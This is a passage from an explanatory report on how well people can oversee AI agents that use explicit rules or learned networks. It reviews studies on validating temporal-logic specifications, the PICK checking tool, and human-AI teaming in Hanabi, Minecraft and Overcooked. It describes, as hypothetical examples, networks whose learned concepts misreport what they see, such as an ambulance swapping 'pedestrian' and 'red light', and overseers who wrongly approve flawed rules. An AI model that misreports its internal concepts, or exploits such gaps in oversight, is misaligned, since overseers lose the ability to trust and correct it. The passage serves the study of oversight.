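In the example, log_4(8) is 1.5, so at least two labels are needed. In the worst case, every output whose meaning is in doubt needs a label. Each "label" here settles what one output means, whereas a real network would need many labeled pictures to learn a concept.

As Marra and colleagues note, labeling also gives up one attraction of these systems, that developers can train them without it. Pretrained vision and language models can supply named concepts without new human labels, but a system built on them may inherit their mistakes. The pretrained models are unlikely to confuse a pedestrian with a traffic light, but their classification of plates as clean is more likely to differ from a particular household's.

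Developers can also train a network on several tasks that use the same concepts in different ways. If it has to produce the right actions for both the car and the ambulance, the swap no longer works. Only three of the 26 shortcuts still work, and in all three the network misreports the traffic light when there is a pedestrian in the road. However, someone has to find a suitable second task and collect correct actions for it.

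If the ambiguity remains, the network's probabilities can at least reflect it. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), a network should spread its probability evenly over the readings that fit the data equally well. An overseer would then know which concepts to distrust. Many systems can't do this because they treat concepts as independent. Suppose there is either a pedestrian or a red light, but the data don't determine which. If the network gives each an independent probability of 50%, the chance of neither is 0.5 × 0.5, so the car has a 25% chance of driving on. Training penalizes that, which pushes the network to assign a high probability to one reading without any evidence for it.

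Developers can avoid this by combining several networks that have learned different readings, or by using one that represents the concepts jointly. Both methods make the system more complicated, and neither identifies the correct reading. An ambulance whose system is uncertain would still have to stop or ask a person. Marconato and colleagues consider finding an effective remedy that doesn't need a lot of labeling to be an open problem.

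### What the derivation still gets right

People who favor explicit rules can accept all this and still argue that the derivation shows which facts and rules produced the action. Marra and colleagues describe explanations from the symbolic part as "faithful to the explicit symbolic computation", but add that they don't explain how the network produced its symbols. The ambulance with the swapped concepts did drive on because the fact "pedestrian" was false. An engineer can compare that fact with the dashcam picture and trace the error to the network rather than the rule. A chain of thought, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that the stated reason affected the action.

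A person can also easily correct the mistake in a single case by changing "pedestrian" to true, which makes the ambulance stop without any change to the rule. Yang argues that people can also use readable checkpoints to assign responsibility, because they can trace a bad outcome to a particular step instead of to the system as a whole.

People can also test named concepts one at a time. An engineer could show the network a picture of a pedestrian with no red light and read its report, and the swap would be obvious from the first picture. A network that goes straight from pictures to actions has no report to check. Rarer errors take more pictures to find. A concept that is wrong 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tests with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 correct reports are fairly good evidence of an error rate below 1%. Testing 21 concepts this way would take up to 6,300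 labeled pictures, which is a lot of work but much less than labeling a large training set.

Marconato and colleagues write that shortcuts are not an issue where the only goal is accurate outputs that obey the rules. But an overseer reads the concepts to find out why an agent acted and to predict what it will do under a new rule, and shortcuts can make both the explanation and the prediction wrong.

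### Testing the words that a team shares

In a team, agents act on one another's symbols too. Suppose one kitchen agent has learned to call a plate clean if it has been through the dishwasher, and another if it has no visible dirt. In training, every spotless plate had come out of the dishwasher, so the two agents never disagreed. Then a guest wipes down a plate that held raw chicken. The second agent reports that the plate is clean, and the first serves toast on it. The message is readable and both agents' derivations are correct, but nothing in the message or the derivations shows that the agents mean different things by "clean".

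To find out whether a team has this problem, researchers would have to test its concepts on situations outside training where the possible meanings give different answers, such as a wiped plate or a washed plate with a stain. They would need to score what each agent reports separately from what it does, since an agent can act correctly even when its concept is wrong. Comparing the agents with each other would expose the disagreement about plates, but agents trained on the same data could share the same wrong meaning, so researchers also need to know the correct answer. This is easy in a simulated home if the simulator records which plates have been washed. All eight of Takemura and colleagues' tasks involve a single system, so they can't show how often teammates disagree about a word.

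A team that passes would need retesting whenever its developers retrain an agent or add a concept. Marconato and colleagues imagine teaching the car with the swapped concepts to stop at stop signs too. The network may then learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, and the car would still stop whenever it should.

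## Whether people can tell from the rules what an agent will do

Even if every symbol in a kitchen program means what people take it to mean, an overseer still has to work out what the rules allow. Engineers distinguish between verification, checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation, judging whether those requirements describe what people want. Software can do much of the verification, but a person has to do the validation, and researchers who favor explicit rules often assume that a person can do this by reading the rules.

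### Rules that are too long to follow

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, by Zachary Lipton, argues that no type of model is inherently easy to understand. People can only keep so much in mind, so a long rule list or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions before each decision can have about a million branches, and checking them all at one per second would take 12 days of nonstop work.

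This argument shows that written rules aren't always easy to follow, but not that networks are easier, since the networks that run useful agents are rarely small. Lipton describes a second kind of transparency, in which each part of a model makes sense on its own. A rule list of any length can have this kind of transparency if its terms are meaningful, while a single parameter in a large network usually means nothing to a reader.

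Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured how complexity affects people's speed and accuracy in applying rules. They wrote small sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether one was correct, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether it was correct. Longer rule sets added around 10 seconds to an answer and extra intermediate concepts added around 20 seconds, but neither had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which probably explains why complexity made them slower rather than less accurate.

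The type of question did affect accuracy. In the test of rule-set size that used medicines, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simple prediction. The researchers had excluded more than half of the 900 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the remaining participants were already fairly good at logic. The largest sets had ten rules.

Giving an intermediate concept its own name and definition slowed people down, compared with spelling it out in every rule that used it, which surprised the researchers. Programmers usually name such concepts to make their code easier to read.

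### A rule that is easy to translate

Many of the rules that people write for robots are about time. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, and the □ in the proofs by Dennis and colleagues, meaning "at every future moment", is one of its symbols. Another way to write □ is G, for "globally". F, for "finally", means "at some point". Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds time limits to these, so a rule about the fridge could look like this:

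```
G( fridge_open → F[0,5] ¬fridge_open )
```

In English, the rule is that whenever the fridge is open, it will be closed within five steps. Anyone who has learned the symbols can make this translation, but it is harder to see everything that the rule allows. An assistant could leave the fridge open for five steps, close it for one, and repeat this all night without breaking the rule, and the fridge would be open five sixths of the time. An assistant that never opened the fridge would also obey the rule, but it could not fetch any eggs.

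Someone who reads the rule and pictures an assistant fetching eggs and shutting the door has thought of only one of the three permitted behaviors. To validate a rule, a person has to consider every behavior it permits.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes LIMP, a robotics system that translates a person's instruction into temporal logic and then plans from the translation. The plan is correct relative to that translation, but someone still has to inspect the translation to find out whether it expresses what the person wanted.

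### Capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can do this kind of checking. Their 62 participants included members of the public and some experts in formal methods, the mathematical techniques that engineers use to specify and check systems. Each person judged 30 cases. A case consisted of a map for a game of capture the flag, played on a grid, and a specification in STL that limited the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. There were three possible answers:

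- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that meet it lose.

On average, people got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

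Participants leaned towards approval. More often than not, they approved both valid specifications and those that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. For an overseer, wrongly approving a bad rule is worse than wrongly rejecting a good one, because it lets the agent fail instead of just wasting time.

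Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main problem, since accuracy did not differ significantly whether people saw the raw formula, an indented English version, or a decision tree. People preferred the English version, though. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, although the specifications tested ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols.

People more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28). However, the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so an overseer would learn very little by asking such an expert how sure they were.

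Siu told MIT News that claims of interpretability might be true in some abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation". The paper is more cautious and does not apply its results directly to real robots. Its participants were new to the task and had little at stake, earning 67 cents per correct answer. Someone who checks one robot's rules for a living, and would be blamed for an accident, might do better. But that robot's rules would probably be longer than those in the study, and the other agents would move.

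### Claims that nobody tested

Siu and colleagues also looked for evidence that people can easily interpret temporal logic. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about their own methods. Three cited social-science research to support it, but none used that research to design the method. None tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the specifications.

Studies with people are also rare outside temporal logic. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that 128 of 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability or interpretability (0.7%) reported such a study. Some of the other papers may never have claimed that people would understand the result, so the share is probably higher among papers that did. Even so, advocates of readable rules and advocates of tools for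 explaining networks have both mostly taken human understanding for granted.

### Making people show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tried to improve people's judgments by making them construct examples. In their game, a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as either "always wins" or "could lose".

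One group only read the specification. Before answering, the other two had to draw routes that it allowed, either three winning routes to approve it or one losing route to reject it. For one of these two groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
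| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. All three groups did better than the 50% expected by chance, but the differences among them were not significant. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after exclusions. The 5-point gap between reading only and drawing with feedback has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so drawing routes, which took longer, could have helped noticeably or not at all.

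The routes people drew suggest why drawing them helped so little. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it had apparently understood the rule well enough to follow it, found some winning routes, and taken these as proof that it was valid. But three winning routes don't prove that every allowed route wins, while one allowed route that loses is enough to prove the specification invalid. Some of the people who rightly rejected a specification had probably drawn a losing route that it didn't allow, so they would have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

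One participant's better approach was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to work out whether it would reach the goal in time. A model checker looks for failures in much the same way.

### Why the two averages don't compare

It would be a mistake to conclude from the rise from 45% to 65% that people had become better at validation, or that the second study had found a better way to present the rules. With two possible answers instead of three, people will be right more often by luck. One rough correction assumes that a person either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options:

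```
share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

2023:  (0.45 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.18
2024:  (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30
```

This reduces the gap from 20 points to 12, but the assumption is doubtful because people in the first study did not guess evenly. The studies also differed in that the second used a simpler game but longer specifications, of 43 to 97 symbols, and its averages leave out eight people who gave up. Accuracy in the second study did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve may depend on how researchers set up the task.

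Neither study included a learned model, so neither shows that neural networks are easier to validate. A person judging a neural policy in the same game would have no specification to read. They could watch the agent play, but they would probably never see a losing route that it took once in a thousand games. A fair comparison would give some people the rules, some a sample of games played by a learned agent, and some both, all with the same amount of time. It would also need teammates who react to one another. Siu and colleagues wrote their specifications for a team, but the team's opponents did not move.

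### Common misreadings

People can also misread the rule itself, before they start thinking about every possible plan. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Several classes of students who had been learning temporal logic, and 29 researchers with some experience of it, answered questions about it. In the two later student groups, 47% of the formulas written from an English description were wrong, as were 23% to 24% of the translations from a formula into English. The researchers' error rates were 28% and 15%. Judging whether one particular run satisfied a formula was easiest, with about 12% to 14% of the students' answers and 3% of the researchers' showing a misconception.

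Three misreadings were especially common:

- People assume that a rule always applies when it doesn't say so. Without the G at the front, the fridge rule would cover only the first moment, and the assistant could leave the fridge open at any later time.
- People forget that "x until y" promises that y will happen. "The assistant waits until the person leaves" is false in temporal logic if the person never leaves.
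- People read "eventually" as picking out the first time that something happens.

The third of these misled four of the researchers, who had to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". A typical wrong answer was this, where X means "in the next state":

```
F( red ∧ X( G( ¬red ) ) )
```

The formula requires a moment when the light is on and then stays off forever, but it also allows the light to flash on and off many times before that moment. A reader who assumes that F refers to the first flash will miss this possibility.

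Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the answers about single runs and found that people were right more often than in capture the flag. They still saw signs of the same bias, because people found it harder to recognize a run that broke a formula than one that satisfied it.

When people use rules to check agents, a mistake in a formula can let bad behavior pass the check, as the hotel rule for the trip to Paris could have done. Rereading that rule would have exposed the mistake, but rereading may not help a designer who has misunderstood the notation.

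### Judging examples instead of rules

If people are better at judging a single run than a formula, overseers could give them runs to judge. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe a tool called PICK that does this:

1. A person describes the rule they want in ordinary language, and a language model writes several candidate rules.
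2. Software works out cases on which the candidates disagree and shows the person two at a time.
3. The person accepts or rejects each case, or marks it as unsure. Each verdict can count for or against several candidates at once.
4. A candidate drops out after two votes against it. The process ends when one candidate is left with enough support, or when none are left.

For the fridge, one candidate might be the rule above, and another might limit the total time the door is open each night. The software could then show a night on which the door is repeatedly open for five steps and closed for one until morning. Anyone who saw this pattern would reject it, though few people would think of it from reading the formula.

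Prasad and colleagues compared this with reading the candidates in two kinds of task. One used patterns that describe which pieces of text to accept, such as valid dates. The other used access policies, which state who may do what to which documents or machines and are closer to the rules an overseer might write for agents. Each group had 50 people. The table shows how many got each problem right by reading the candidates and how many by rating cases without seeing them.

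| Problem | Read candidates | Rated cases | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: strings of a's and b's | 22% | 72% | Yes |
| Text: times of day | 62% | 84% | Yes |
| Text: dates | 26% | 66% | Yes |
| Text: variable names | 50% | 58% | No |
| Access: accounting | 40% | 70% | Yes |
| Access: grading | 46% | 66% | No |
| Access: technology | 46% | 64% | No |

People who rated cases did better on all seven problems than people who only read the candidates, though the difference was significant on only four. Letting people see the candidates while they rated cases made no significant difference. Even people who regularly used such text patterns misread them. Of the 13 regular users who only read the candidates, none solved both the a's-and-b's problem and the dates problem. None of the candidates in the dates problem was correct, so the right response was to reject them all, and a tool that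 always recommended the least bad candidate would have failed.

The evidence on temporal logic is weaker because nobody in that part of the study read the candidate formulas. Prasad and colleagues instead compared their novices with trained people who had written formulas for the same three problems in earlier studies, including the one by Greenman and colleagues. The novices ended up with the right formula 56% of the time, while the trained people wrote it 43% to 44% of the time. But choosing from a set that contains the right answer is easier than writing it from scratch, and the difference was significant on only one problem, about a light that is on in exactly one state.

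PICK's method can also miss mistakes that all the candidates share, because it looks for cases on which they disagree. If every candidate allows the fridge to be open for most of the night, the person may never see that case. For access policies, each case is a single request by one person to do one thing, so it stays short however long the policy gets. A case for a team of agents would have to show what all of them did, so it would get longer as the team grew.

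PICK still depends on explicit rules, although people don't need to read them. Because the rules have exact meanings, the software can find a case where two of them give different results. With two neural policies, it could run both and look for differences, but it would have no general way to calculate where they differ. This suggests that explicit rules can be useful even when they are hard to read, because software can reason about them and show people the few cases that need human judgment.

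### Smaller questions and better training

Supporters of explicit rules can object that people in the capture-the-flag games were doing a job that a computer should do. Winning is easy to define in these games, so a model checker could search for a losing plan without human help. Hurley and colleagues chose an easy definition to stand in for wishes that are hard to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". Where people can write down what they want, they could leave the search to software and read only the requirement. They would still have to read it correctly, and Greenman and colleagues found many mistakes in one-line requirements.

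Better presentation might also help, if it changes what people have to do. Translating formulas into English didn't improve accuracy in capture the flag. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one in front of them, and showing example runs alongside each. The results for PICK give both ideas some support. Hurley and colleagues propose that software look for runs that only just satisfy a specification, since these are good ones to check for problems. STL makes this possible because it can score the margin by which a run meets each requirement.

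The evidence on training is mixed. In the first capture-the-flag study, people familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher. The second study found no significant difference, but only seven of its participants had much familiarity with them. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Vinter in which computer scientists' years of experience were a better predictor of how accurately they interpreted specifications than their type of training. Drawing examples is a form of active learning, which usually takes months to work, but Hurley and colleagues gave people only one session. Both teams suggest training people to look for loopholes, as auditors and lawyers do, but neither has tested this.

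Explicit rules may help most with questions about single decisions. When KAT answers a question about one step of its plan, the person has to follow only a few facts and rules, and can ignore the plans it might have made in other kitchens. Lage and colleagues found that people were better at predicting what a rule set would recommend than at answering what-if questions about it, and Greenman and colleagues found that people had less trouble with single runs than with whole formulas. This evidence is indirect, because none of the participants were overseeing an agent. It suggests that rules could help someone who wants to know why the assistant went to the table, but may be less useful to someone who has to decide, before switching it on, whether it will ever leave the fridge open all night.

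## Whether people work better with agents they can follow

The people who judged written rules in those studies didn't work with the agents. A teammate rarely has time to study a specification, but can learn what to expect from an agent by watching it act repeatedly. Researchers have studied this mostly in games, measuring how well the team does, how well people understand the agent, and how much they like it. The results often conflict across these measures.

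### A card game with few hints

Hanabi, the card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, is useful for this research because the players depend on each other but can barely communicate. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards, and together they try to build five piles, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can:

- play a card, which goes on its pile if it is the next one needed and otherwise costs the team one of its three lives;
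- discard a card, which earns back a hint;
- spend one of the team's eight hints to point out all of the partner's cards of one color or one number.

The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, so a perfect game scores 25.

Players have too few hints to describe every card, so experienced players read more into a hint than its literal meaning. For example, if your partner points out a card you have just drawn, they may want you to play it immediately. This saves hints, but only if both players share the convention.

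### SmartBot and Other-Play

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents as partners for people. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote, including conventions that human players commonly use. Other-Play is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a method meant to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

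After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent. The study was single-blind, so the players didn't know which agent they were playing with. Because people get better as they play, the researchers varied which agent came first. Players did score higher in their second set of games.

The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). If the agents were equally good partners, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 71% of the time. This doesn't prove they were equally good, and individual results varied widely. Of the five people whose totals with the two agents differed most, four did better with Other-Play and one did better with SmartBot, by 57 points out of a possible 75.

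People's opinions were much less divided. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and considered it more reliable and a better player. They also said that they understood it better and that it understood them better. Mental effort was the only comparison without a clear favorite, partly because some people found Other-Play undemanding once they had given up on it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

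Doing well with Other-Play didn't make people prefer it. Three people scored 24 in a game with it, one point short of perfect, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced and the 10 novices gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the novices did. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge less useful. They also note that experience was significantly correlated with score only in games with SmartBot, but the two correlations (0.25 and 0.19) are so close that this adds little support for their explanation.

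### Rules that nobody saw

The players judged both agents by their moves and never saw SmartBot's rules, so the study is about how easy the agents' behavior was to follow, not about inspecting how they work. When players agreed that they understood an agent's intentions, they were reporting an impression, because nobody tested whether they could predict its next move.

SmartBot's advantage may have come from using human conventions rather than from having written rules. Players already knew some of those conventions from games with other people. Other-Play's training assumes that its partners have learned to play in a similar way, which people haven't. The training also doesn't always prevent private conventions. Some versions of Other-Play use a color hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which a human partner would be unlikely to guess. A programmer could write the same convention into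 a rule-based agent, and it would be just as confusing.

A larger Hanabi study also found that people favored a rule-based partner, but its learned agent had an obvious handicap. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a learned agent called Rainbow. These are their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6:

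| Rating | Human | Piers (rules) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity overall | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Item about predictability | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| The student's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Piers's rules come from human play, and students found Piers as predictable as a person. Rainbow learned the game by playing only with Piers, and agents trained with a single partner usually do badly with others. Its low ratings may therefore reflect this narrow training more than learning in general. Attig and colleagues wanted partners of clearly different quality because they were testing a new questionnaire, and they had predicted this order. The last row is also a reason for caution about such ratings, because students thought they had contributed about equally well with every partner.

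### Learned partners that people prefer

People can also prefer learned agents to rule-based ones. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) tested eight Hanabi agents with 241 people, each of whom played four games with one agent and four with another. Participants gave some of the highest ratings to a family of learned agents called Off-Belief, and rated them above the rule-based agents. The simplest Off-Belief agent chooses its moves from what the game itself reveals, without relying on any convention about what a partner's moves mean. Each more advanced version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it.

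SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings this time. The 2025 paper presents this as agreeing with the 2021 result, which is puzzling because the earlier players clearly preferred SmartBot. Fewer of the new players were experienced, which could explain the difference if experts are the ones who dislike Other-Play. In 2021, about two thirds of players rated their experience above 5 on a seven-point scale, whereas in 2025 fewer than 40% rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or higher.

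Team scores were a poor guide to people's preferences. Leaving out an agent that moved at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was 0.20, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The best predictor was how closely an agent's moves were related to the moves just before them, with a correlation of 0.33, or about 11% of the variation. People gave the highest ratings to agents in the middle on this measure.

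People also seemed to dislike obvious blunders, such as discarding a card that earlier hints had shown to be playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that making this mistake one percentage point more often goes with a 9-point drop in the teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale. However, every agent except the random one made it in at most about 0.5% of turns, so a full percentage point is larger than any difference among those agents. The comparison included only seven agents, so people may also have disliked something else about the ones that blundered more.

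### A decision tree on the screen

To find out whether inspection helps, researchers have to show people how the agent decides. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, did this in the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house while a robot gathers wood and stone, makes tools, and leaves supplies in a shared chest. The robot chooses its next job using a decision tree with four leaves, the end points that hold its possible choices. A tree of that size might look like this:

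```
Is there little wood in the chest?
  yes → Is the human chopping wood?   yes → mine stone
                                      no  → chop wood
  no  → Does the robot have a pickaxe? yes → mine stone
                                      no  → make a pickaxe
```

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing. They watched about ten minutes of play with no explanation, ten with a short status line such as "Mine Cobblestone", and ten with the full tree, which highlighted the branch in use. Every two minutes the game disappeared from the screen and they answered multiple-choice questions.

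| Type of question | Example | Status line | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening | How much wood is in the chest? | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| How the robot decides | Does it consider whether the human is crafting? | Better than no explanation | Better than the status line |
| What it will do | What would make it chop birch wood? | No significant gain | Better than no explanation |

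This is fairly direct evidence that seeing an agent's rules can help people understand and predict it. But the study partly tested reading and memory, because the tree displayed the answers to many of the questions, such as which facts the robot considered. The trees were also tiny, and the viewers had no other task while they watched.

### Building and reading at the same time

In the second experiment, thirty Minecraft players, each with at least 20 hours of experience, built an 89-piece house with the robot's help. They built it three times, once with each kind of display. The researchers told the players they were working with three different robots, but the program was the same each time.

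Paleja and colleagues divided the players into 13 novices and 17 experts according to how quickly they had built the house alone. Novices built faster with the status line than with either the tree or no explanation, but the tree gave them no advantage over no explanation. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one. Some players also saw a second tree, which showed how the robot inferred what the human was doing, and experts who saw both trees were slower than those who saw only one.

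The researchers think experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so they spent attention on the explanations but learned little from them. This is plausible, but the groups were small, and the researchers divided the players only after noticing two clusters in their building times.

Despite this, people rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation. Both robots ran the same program, so the display most likely caused the difference. The ratings followed a similar pattern for novices and experts, although explanations had made the experts slower. A company that relied on customer ratings might therefore add a display that slows down its most skilled users.

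The study doesn't compare symbolic agents with learned ones. Every player worked with the same robot, and only the display changed. The researchers designed the robot's trees by hand and tuned them in a pilot with 30 people to make the robot helpful. The results therefore show what happens when people can see a good agent's rules. A neural network that chose the same jobs might have been just as good a partner.

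The display that helped novices build faster didn't depend on written rules either. A status line only shows what the robot is doing now, so any agent with a short list of named actions could have one, including a neural network. In the kitchen, "getting the eggs" may be all the person making toast needs to read. The tree is more useful to someone who needs to predict what the assistant will do if there are no eggs.

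### Letting people edit the tree

Seeing a rule may help more if people can change it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested this with a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players make and deliver soup. Each of 50 people worked with one of five kinds of partner:

- a decision tree that the person could see and edit between rounds;
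- a visible tree that the computer retrained for five minutes between rounds, using the person's recent play;
- a visible tree that never changed;
- the same unchanging tree, but hidden;
- a neural network that had trained with many different partners.

Unlike the Minecraft study, this one tested readable policies that were learned, since reinforcement learning had produced all the trees. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the first, a barrier forces the players to pass ingredients to each other. In the second, they can work separately, but they earn more for soups that mix ingredients, which they can make by sharing.

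Showing people the unchanging tree gave them no measurable advantage over hiding it. In the second kitchen, however, teams that could edit the tree scored higher than teams with an unchanging tree and improved over the four rounds. Teams with the retrained tree also improved there. In the first kitchen, no group improved significantly.

The neural network still had the best results overall. Teams with the network beat all the others in the first kitchen, and in the second they beat all except the teams with the editable tree. People's opinions of the network and the editable tree did not differ significantly there either.

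The network was a better player before people played with it, so this isn't a fair test of readability. Trees are harder to train, and after simplification these had only two or three leaves. The editor allowed up to 16 leaves, so people could add behavior that training had failed to produce. Paleja and colleagues found that people familiar with decision trees improved more over the rounds in the second kitchen. Some participants found the editor easy to use, and others found it poor. The study had only ten people for each kind of partner, so it could also have missed moderate differences.

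Even so, the results suggest that readable rules are more valuable when people can change them. Someone who sees that the partner never passes tomatoes can change that before the next round, instead of only working around it as they would with a fixed tree. But the researchers measured the team's score, so the study doesn't show how often people found a specific fault in the tree and fixed it.

### Newer partners

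More recent learned agents are better at adapting to unfamiliar people. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tests an agent that adapts its play to a new partner's strategy. In an experiment with 119 people, teams with this agent scored higher than teams with either of the two agents it was compared with. People also found it more trustworthy and more fluent to work with than one of those two. An agent can therefore become a better partner by learning about people, whether or not they can follow how it makes decisions.

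Language models could both adapt and explain themselves in ordinary words, but there is still little evidence on how well they work as partners. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model to infer its human partner's private goal. The researchers compared it with a version without this step and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their pilot had five participants, far too few to establish which kind of partner is best.

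*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) had more participants, but they played against the agents. One agent used a language model to plan and a learned policy to act, another used only a learned policy, and the third used a behavior tree, a structure of conditions and actions that game designers often write by hand. Nine of the 15 people chose the agent with the language model as the most human-like, five chose the one with only a learned policy, and one chose the behavior tree, though no agent scored above neutral for human-likeness. Some participants liked feeling that an agent was adapting to their play. Being hard to predict helps an opponent, however, so an agent that plays well against people may not be the best one to work with them.

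### Why liking an agent isn't the same as overseeing it

The 2021 Hanabi study and the Minecraft experiments are the most useful pair for comparing what people like with what helps them:

| Measure | Hanabi: SmartBot or Other-Play? | Minecraft: does showing the tree help? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | SmartBot | Yes, people rated the robot higher |
| Understanding | SmartBot, according to the players | Yes, according to a test |
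| Team performance | No significant difference | No gain for novices, and explanations slowed experts |
| Catching the agent's mistakes | Not measured | Not measured |

In both studies, people preferred the agent they found easier to follow, but without a matching gain in performance. This preference may be reasonable, since working with a baffling partner is unpleasant even when it goes well. The results also leave open whether understanding an agent helps teamwork. In the Minecraft study, different people took the test and built the house, so we don't know whether those who understood the robot best also built fastest.

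None of this shows whether people can catch an agent's mistakes, which an overseer has to do. A Hanabi score reflects a team's mistakes, but not whether anyone noticed them. The Minecraft questions covered what the robot was doing, how it decided and what it would do next, but not whether it had done something wrong. A person could correctly predict that the robot will chop more wood without noticing that it already has enough for the house.

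People who understand an agent better may not catch more of its mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how a formula worked were worse at correcting its large errors. The Minecraft experts also seem to have had trouble reading and building at once. People could miss more mistakes with a display than without one if it makes them trust the agent more and leaves them less time to watch it.

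The 2025 Hanabi study came closest to measuring this. Players could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, although pressing it had no effect on the agent. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the agent had played a card that the hints had already ruled out. Of those that followed a discard, 13% came after it had thrown away a card that the hints had shown to be playable. These figures give the share of presses that followed clear blunders, but an overseer needs to know the share of blunders that people caught:

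```
reported:  blunders flagged / all button presses
needed:    blunders flagged / all blunders
```

If people pressed the button 100 times and 43 presses followed blunders, they might have caught every blunder or only 43 out of 430.

To measure this properly, researchers could build mistakes into an agent at known moments, then count how many of those mistakes people catch and how many good moves they wrongly flag. They would need a symbolic agent and a learned one that are equally good at the task, and participants who are busy with their own work. Some participants would see the symbolic agent's rules, and the others would see only a status line for either the symbolic agent or the learned one.

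The mistakes should be of two kinds, those where the agent breaks its rule and those where the rule itself is wrong. Suppose a kitchen assistant's rule is to put a plate away once it has been rinsed. If it puts away an unrinsed plate, someone who can see the rule has a good chance of noticing. If it rinses a plate that held raw chicken and then puts it away, it has followed the rule exactly, and people who see the rule might even conclude that the plate is clean.

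## What explicit reasoning costs in performance

An overseer might accept a slower household assistant if people can check its rules, but first needs to know how much slower it is. Researchers usually expect assistants with explicit rules to perform somewhat worse than learned ones, because training can produce strategies that nobody wrote down. For example, a learned assistant might save time by setting the table while the bread is toasting, even if no programmer thought of it.

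Defenders of explicit reasoning usually reply that written knowledge can replace a lot of data. A football agent with a rule against shooting from far away doesn't have to miss thousands of long shots to learn to avoid them. Whether this advantage outweighs the loss in performance depends on how much the designers know about the task and how much practice the learned agent can get.

A similar trade-off exists among readable policies. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes scheduling policies written as short programs. Deeper programs can perform better but are harder to understand, so the researchers limited the depth to four.

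### Half-field football

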